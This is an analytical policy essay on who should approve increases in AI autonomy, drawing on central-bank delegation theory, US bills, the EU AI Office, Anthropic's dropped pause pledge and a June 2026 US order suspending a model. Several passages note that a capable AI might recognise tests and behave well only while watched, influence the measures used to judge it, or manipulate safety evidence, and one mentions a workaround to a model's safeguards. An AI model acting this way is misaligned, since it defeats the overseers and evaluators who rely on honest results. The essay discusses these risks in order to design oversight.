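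Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU may give to bodies that the treaties do not mention, which would include a separate European agency for approving autonomy steps. An agency that applied precise criteria would probably be lawful, but one that weighed the benefits of autonomy against the risk of a blackout would be easier to challenge.

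The office has a better way of paying for expertise than most of the American proposals. It buys technical help from outside organisations, including METR, which advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. The office pays for that advice with public money, so METR does not need to please the developer whose model is under discussion.

### Bills before the next Congress

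The US elections of November 2026 made federal legislation more likely, but not an independent regulator. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, and in both houses they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has rejected the idea of new federal rules for the industry.

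The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers developers whose models need more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Whether those laws stand matters for verification because the states have gone further than Congress. The Justice Department already has a task force, ordered by Trump in December 2025, to challenge state AI laws.

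Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a related proposal that Amodei made on 30 November. Under this proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the most advanced models, and the law would allow a model to be blocked if its abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

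The waiting period is the closest any of these proposals comes to a rule on autonomy steps. It applies to a specific kind of work and gives outsiders time to look for problems before a developer relies on the model. But a fixed delay treats safe and dangerous models alike unless someone has the power to extend it. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait on its own models, which is much shorter than the wait its head recommends for everybody.

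### How the designs compare

The table uses the Federal Reserve as the central bank because most of the proposals are American. The Federal Reserve has the advantage of both legal protection against dismissal over policy and income that does not come from the companies it regulates. A law could give an American AI regulator that kind of income, but after *Slaughter* only a private body could have the protection against dismissal.

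| Body | Who sets the goal | Who decides | Who can dismiss the deciders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Congress, in broad terms; the Federal Reserve sets the number | A committee of twelve | The president can dismiss governors, but only for cause | Mainly interest on the bonds it owns |
| Developers under the White House accord | Each company, within broad voluntary promises | Company managers | The company's board | The company |
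| Blumenthal and Hawley's commission, after *Slaughter* | Congress | Commissioners | The president, at will | Congress, unless it allows licence fees |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, together with federal agencies | A board of technical experts | Not settled | AI companies |
| Treasury-backed plan | AI and financial companies, under government supervision | A regulator reporting to the SEC | Not settled | Not settled |
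| Mark Thomas's industry body | Congress sets the scope; the body writes rules that a federal agency must approve | The body, with appeals to the agency and the courts | Only the board can dismiss its members; the president can dismiss the agency's head | Sellers of computing power, through a levy |
| Licensed private verifiers | A legislature or regulator | Verifiers measure; the government decides | The licensing authority can withdraw a licence; a developer may be able to choose another verifier | Often the developer; a common fund would be safer |
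| EU AI Office | The European Parliament and national governments | The European Commission | The European Commission controls the office's staff | The EU budget |

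## Do the reasons for delegation hold for AI autonomy?

Central banks pass most of the tests that scholars set for delegation. A body that approved AI autonomy would easily pass some of them in a field like the power grid, but it would struggle with others in almost any field. Paul Tucker wants all seven of his conditions to hold before a legislature creates an independent agency. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) instead compares politicians with appointed experts one task at a time. Its criteria include whether voters' wishes are stable, how much lobbyists have at stake and whether someone has to compensate the losers.

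### Goals, preferences and tools

A legislature can specify a goal for the grid, such as fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 years of operation, even though checking whether it has been met would take decades. It is harder to say whether the public's wishes are stable enough to set the goal in advance. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the law fixes an expert's mission before anyone knows what voters will want later. Suppose there is a 70% chance voters will care most about reliable power and a 30% chance they will care most about keeping people in charge of the grid. If the law makes reliability the goal, the expert puts all their effort into it, and there is a 30% chance that effort serves the wrong aim. A politician can see what voters want and change course. Alesina and Tabellini think this helps explain why governments delegate monetary policy but keep control of foreign policy,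 where American preferences changed abruptly after the attacks of September 2001.

The case for delegation is strongest for the electricity grid, where an approving body would start with a settled goal, because almost everyone has wanted the lights to stay on for a century. People have had much less time to decide what they want from AI in schools, courts or care homes. A review of Tucker's book warns that handing an unsettled question to an agency only moves the dispute there, and damages the standing of agencies with better reasons to exist. Politicians have almost no control over the budget of the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, yet consumer protection stayed so divisive that after the 2016 election the president's own budget director became its acting head, as Money and Banking notes. A legislature would therefore do better to create approving bodies for fields with settled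 goals than one body for every use of AI.

Tucker also wants good reason to expect that an agency's tools will work. Refusing permission works well enough, because a system with no connection to the grid's switches can't use them to cause a blackout. Tests are much less dependable. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests were too weak to show that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

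### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Delegation helps most when people in power have trouble keeping a promise, and AI developers have already had this trouble. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and Tucker uses the same image for what keeps central bankers to an unpopular goal.

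The old pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second made it much easier. The pledge also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a costly pause.

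This looks like time inconsistency, since the promise was easy to make in 2023 but hard to keep by 2026. Anthropic gives a different explanation in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened.

In a simple example of why the distinction matters, two developers each decide whether to wait for better safeguards. The numbers measure how well one of them does.

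| | Its rival waits | Its rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 3 | 0 |
| It goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get a payoff of 1. If one binds itself to wait, the other still goes ahead, and the one that waits gets 0. By contrast, a country that cures its inflation bias gains even if every other country keeps inflating. In the wage contract example, its loss falls from 6 to 4.

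A law that made both developers wait would raise each developer's payoff from 1 to 3. An approving body could solve the problem for all the companies it covers, which no company can do alone. Anthropic comes close to asking for this in its policy, which recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. The policy also commits Anthropic to aim for stricter standards when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

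Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. An outside body would take over those tasks.

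Governments face the same choice as the two developers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes governments that are loosening their AI rules to compete, and companies that warn of moving development to less restrictive countries. A national body can't make foreign rivals wait. A government that believes its rivals are racing ahead has a reason to overrule its own experts, and a law that protects those experts only delays this.

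### Where the inflation model fails

The benefit of surprise inflation disappears once people expect it, but the benefits of AI autonomy would not. If an AI system cuts the cost of running a grid by £50 million a year, customers save that money whether or not they expected it. A government that approves the system too early therefore still gains a real benefit, and taking away its power to do so means losing that benefit.

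The remaining problem is timing. Suppose an early approval saves money immediately but adds a 1% chance of a large blackout each year. A minister with four years left in office has a 96% chance of leaving before one happens. Alesina and Tabellini recommend experts for decisions like this, because experts often serve longer than politicians and can be blamed later for a short-sighted decision. They cite a study of American states in which elected regulators kept electricity prices lower than appointed ones did. They think the elected regulators probably did this by discouraging investment.

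But ministers could also be too cautious. Newspapers put blackouts on the front page but rarely report the savings lost when a minister refuses a system. A minister who expected blame for any accident might refuse a system safer than the engineers it would replace. The inflation bias always pushes inflation up, so Rogoff proposed correcting it by appointing a conservative central banker. Nobody knows whether the bias in AI approvals favours approval or refusal, and it may change after the first serious accident, so a legislature can't correct it by choosing unusually strict members for the approving body.

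Alesina and Tabellini also point out that short-sighted politicians can sometimes keep the decision if an expert watches them and tells voters what they do. Their example is the European Union's limits on government deficits. Governments broke the limits without paying the fines, but the warnings from Brussels drew voters' attention to the deficits. An approving body that only published its opinion would be easier to create than one with the power to refuse, especially in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*. It would work for mistakes that voters can punish and a new government can undo, but it would be little use if a developer had already published a model's weights.

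### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Politicians can also break promises by being too strict. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, after two months of giving a limited group early access and briefing the American government. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone who was not American, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

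According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration it saw, this method exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, though. The government had good reason to worry about a tool that might help hackers, and it never published the evidence that would let outsiders decide who was right.

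The restrictions ended within weeks, but customers had learned that they could lose a model overnight. That risk would make a grid operator hesitate to train its staff around an AI system, just as investors hesitate to build a power station if a minister might later force its prices down. Wilf-Townsend also thinks the government singled out one company when its competitors may have posed similar risks. In February, the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a threat to the supply chain after it refused some terms in a military contract, but a federal court blocked the move.

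The order is therefore better evidence for delegation than the lost pledge. An approving body with published standards and a duty to give reasons would make permissions more reliable for those who depend on them. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But the president would keep his export powers whatever Congress did about autonomy steps, and Wilf-Townsend thinks it would be unwise to hand national security reviews to outsiders. An approving body could make such orders rarer, but not rule them out, by dealing with ordinary risks before they became emergencies.

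### When the experts work for the industry

Alesina and Tabellini's case for experts rests on their wish to look able. In the model, a result is the sum of ability, effort and luck:

y = θ + a + ε

Here y is the result, θ (theta) is the official's ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Observers see only y. They treat a share β (beta) of a good result as a sign of ability:

β = σ²θ / (σ²θ + σ²ε)

σ²θ measures how much ability varies, and σ²ε measures how much luck varies. β is also the expert's reward for a little more effort. If ability and luck vary equally, β is 0.5. If luck varies 99 times as much as ability, β falls to 0.01, and the expert has almost no reason to try.

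An approving body would be close to that second case, since we could learn little about its members from years without a blackout. A politician's incentive also weakens as luck matters more, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring favours neither politicians nor experts. But in their formulas, the expert's incentive in this example falls fiftyfold and the politician's only about sevenfold.

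One argument for delegation is that other experts can judge an official's work more closely than voters can. Academic economists, for example, can read the Bank of England's minutes and judge whether the reasoning was sound. But many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them. Members of the approving body who want those people's respect, or a job alongside them, have a reason to approve. Central bankers also go on to jobs in finance, but a change in the policy rate affects every firm at once. An approving body would often be deciding whether a single company could sell its product, and that company might hire some of the body's members the next year.

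This problem is smaller for the power grid. Judging whether an AI system should disconnect an overloaded line takes knowledge of power lines as well as of AI, and most people who know power lines don't work for AI developers. A body reviewing AI systems on the grid could fill half its seats with power engineers. Public funding for university researchers and outside testers would also help, provided the law gave them access to the models. A body reviewing AI systems that do AI research would have no separate profession to draw on, because nearly everything its reviewers need to know is about AI development.

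The companies' influence over politicians is the best argument on the other side. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an interest group gives a politician campaign money, which lowers the standard of results that voters demand before re-electing the politician. Lobbying can be worthwhile for the group once an extra unit of money lowers that standard by more than 1/(1 + γ), where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the group wants a favour. This threshold is half a unit if γ is 1, but only a tenth of a unit if γ is 9. When a few companies have billions at stake, they will lobby even if campaign money sways very few votes.

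Experts have no campaigns to pay for, so a company would have to bribe them to influence them, which is risky in a country with good courts. Alesina and Tabellini therefore prefer experts for regulating public utilities, where a small group has a lot to gain. They add in a footnote that a company can also reward a regulator later with a well-paid job. A long ban on such jobs, with a pension generous enough to make it fair, would do more to protect the body that approves AI autonomy than another rule about dismissal.

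### Jobs, liability and human control

Each increase in AI autonomy on the grid threatens somebody's job. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a highway that benefits most people but runs through a few owners' land. A politician can arrange to compensate the owners, but an expert told to build the best highway has neither the authority nor a reason to do so. An approving body whose goal is reliability would likewise ignore the engineers who lose their jobs.

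That is acceptable if the legislature deals with the engineers itself, for instance by making operators pay for retraining. The argument weakens as the steps add up. Replacing forty engineers is a side effect of one step, but hundreds of steps can change who earns a living across the economy, which is a political choice even if no single decision looked like one. Tucker's condition also covers shifts in political power. Wilf-Townsend fears that a handful of AI companies will use their wealth to buy influence, then use that influence to gain more wealth. Experts who assess one system at a time can't stop this, since no single approval causes it.

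Legislatures also need to decide who pays when an approved system fails. Suppose the body lets a system disconnect power lines, and the system blacks out a hospital. The developer could blame the operator's settings, the operator could blame the model, and both could say that the body had allowed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that company law does not make clear who is responsible when an AI system makes the decision in practice. If approval protected companies from lawsuits, it would be worth a lot of money, and the pressure on the body would grow. Its members should therefore not decide how much protection an approval gives.

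Some questions about human control have no technical answer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts whether a convicted person will offend again, but only with warnings about its limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads the ruling as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that the program did no better than untrained volunteers. Even if it had done much better, a defendant might still be owed a decision by a person. Experts can estimate how often a machine would be wrong, but a legislature can't decide from that estimate alone whether a machine should be allowed to send people to prison.

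The same question is less pressing on the power grid, because few people mind whether a person or a machine starts a reserve power station. They might mind who chooses which town loses power in a shortage. Experts could reasonably approve AI autonomy for the first decision under a reliability goal, but elected politicians need to vote on the second.

### Borders

Only the Bank of England can set Bank Rate. If another country lets inflation rise, its currency usually loses value against the pound, which gives Britain some protection from that inflation. The Bank therefore doesn't need a foreign government's permission to keep British inflation at 2%.

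A British approving body would have less control. Washington's order of 12 June arrived at 10:21 at night in London. If Fable 5 had been running part of the British grid, the order would have ended a permission that British experts had granted, and no British official would have known why. The grid operator would need the same reserve of trained engineers that it should keep in case a permission lapses. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

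Borders are less of a problem when the body wants to refuse approval. An AI laboratory can move to a country with looser rules, but a power grid, a hospital or a railway can't, so its operator has to accept the local regulator's decision. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to stop laboratories from playing one country off against another. Accidents can also cross borders, since many grids are connected and a failure in one can spread to the next.

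### Overseers who can no longer judge

Tucker's condition on oversight requires that the legislature be able to supervise the agency. Rost explains why this works for central banks and when it might stop working. Central bankers know more than members of parliament, but the gap is limited. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target and, with help from staff economists, judge whether the governor's explanation makes sense. They can also replace the people in charge.

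Disclosure, questioning and the threat of sanctions can make up for one another. A bank that publishes little may still face hard questions, and a governor who avoids questions may still lose the job. If each check missed one serious mistake in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss only one in a thousand.

Rost argues that this independence depends on an assumption nobody had needed to state: that overseers and experts think in roughly comparable ways. If an AI system held power and its abilities far exceeded those of its overseers, the overseers could not follow what it disclosed, assess its answers or tell when it deserved a sanction. All three checks would fail for the same reason. In the example, the chance of missing a mistake would rise from one in a thousand to one in ten, and probably higher, since each check would also be weaker.

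The British record suggests that human checks are less independent than Rost assumes. In 2021 the Bank of England, most outside forecasters and the MPs who relied on them all underestimated inflation. They could still discover their mistake because rising prices are visible to everyone. This is a reason to give a body that approves AI autonomy goals with visible results wherever possible. Rost accepts that people might trust an authority they don't understand if they can check its record, but warns that a very capable system could learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

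Rost's argument is about AI systems that govern, and it applies only partly to human experts who judge AI. A committee of engineers and computer scientists would think much as legislators do, and parliament could question it as it questions a central bank. The large gap in thinking would be between the committee and the systems it reviewed. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until it ended, the committee could reason clearly and still reach the wrong conclusion. In its policy, Anthropic expects that advanced systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments, and tells developers to allow for the possibility that these systems have manipulated the evidence. Legislators who supervised an honest committee would then be relying on evidence that the committee could not check.

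### AI systems as judges

A committee that had to read thousands of control-room logs would soon want an AI system to do it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for guidance on this kind of delegation in administrative law, the law that controls government agencies. Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims, and supervising AI presents the same difficulty.

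American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject justifications it made up afterwards. They can do this without knowing whether the decision was right. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments.

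Caputo would let AI systems do much of the work on these terms. A system could research what level of risk should trigger a full safety review and propose a number, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. It could also decide how to divide testers' time between possible dangers, as long as it explained its choices and people approved any very large change. He suggests that people should design the most important mechanisms, such as critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely supervise an AI system that designs them.

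The weak point is the requirement to give true reasons. A court can check an official's reasons by reading emails and questioning colleagues under oath, but an AI system can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes researchers will learn to inspect a model's workings well enough to understand it better than people understand human officials. Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features inside a model without explaining its decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the legal standards for delegation and reason-giving are still tied to human officials, so a court would have no settled way to apply them to a machine.

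For now, an approving body could safely use AI systems to search for problems in another system, but not to certify that it has none. If a reviewing system flags a dangerous order in the logs, an engineer can look at that order and decide whether it was dangerous. If it reports that 10 million orders were all harmless, nobody can check them all, and a reviewer built on the same model as the grid system might fail to recognize the same dangers.

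### Splitting the decision

Most doubts about delegation concern the power to approve new kinds of autonomy steps, which may change who holds power or who does the work. Refusing a step leaves things as the legislature last arranged them. A legislature could therefore decide by public vote whether to allow each class of steps, and let experts decide which systems may take steps within an allowed class. The experts could refuse or suspend any step, but could not allow a new class.

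| Decision | Example on the grid | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new class of steps | AI systems may disconnect customers in a shortage | The legislature |
| Approve a step in an open class | One operator's system may disconnect factories that have agreed to it | The approving body |
| Refuse or suspend a step | The system disconnected the wrong factory twice | The approving body |
| Settle whether a step belongs to an open class | Home batteries may or may not count as reserve power | A court |

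This resembles Tucker's rule that only the legislature, or ministers using powers it has given them, may extend an agency's powers. Alesina and Tabellini also find that politicians and experts can do better together than either could alone if politicians choose the mission and can update it as voters' wishes change. The division also fits the evidence about commitment. A legislature in a hurry could open a class too early, but the experts could still refuse every application. Experts who were too friendly with the industry could approve only the kinds of step that legislators had voted to allow.

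In the United States, the president could still dismiss officials who refused to approve a step and appoint others who would. The replacements could approve steps only within the classes that Congress had opened, so the design would limit the damage even if officials had no protection from dismissal.

A new model would need only the experts' approval, because each class describes actions rather than models. This addresses the obvious objection that a legislature may take years to pass a law, while developers release new models every few months. The design would also have to apply only where failure could be severe. If offices needed an act of parliament to let an AI system answer their email, the public would rightly ignore the law. In an emergency, such as a cyberattack too fast for engineers to stop, ministers might need to open a class at once. The law could let them do so for 28 days,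 after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature agreed, as with the Treasury's power over the Bank of England.

A harder problem is that refusals can also do harm. If an AI system would have prevented a blackout, the experts who refused it share responsibility for the blackout, though nobody may ever know. Members who fear blame for accidents will refuse too often. The body could publish its estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal, and a company could appeal to a court if the reasons were poor. The body should also give written reasons for a suspension within days, so that operators don't have to guess the cause the way Anthropic's customers did in June.

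Politicians may also use the design to avoid responsibility. Alesina and Tabellini predict that they will delegate risky tasks to shift the blame and keep tasks that bring in campaign money. A legislature might therefore open a class as broad as "the operation of the electricity system", take credit for modernising it, and leave every difficult choice to the experts. The experts would then have an unranked mandate like the Federal Reserve's, but broader. Courts could help by reading each class narrowly, as American courts do when an agency claims power over a major question without clear authorisation from Congress.

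Rost's account of how limited powers grow raises another objection. A legislature sees that AI systems do well in one field and sensibly opens another to them. Each vote is democratic and made for good reasons, but after twenty such votes people may have given up more control than they would have accepted in one. An expert veto doesn't prevent this, because every system the experts approve may be safe on its own. The legislature could instead let its permissions for all fields expire together every five years, and vote on the whole list after a report on which tasks people could still take back.
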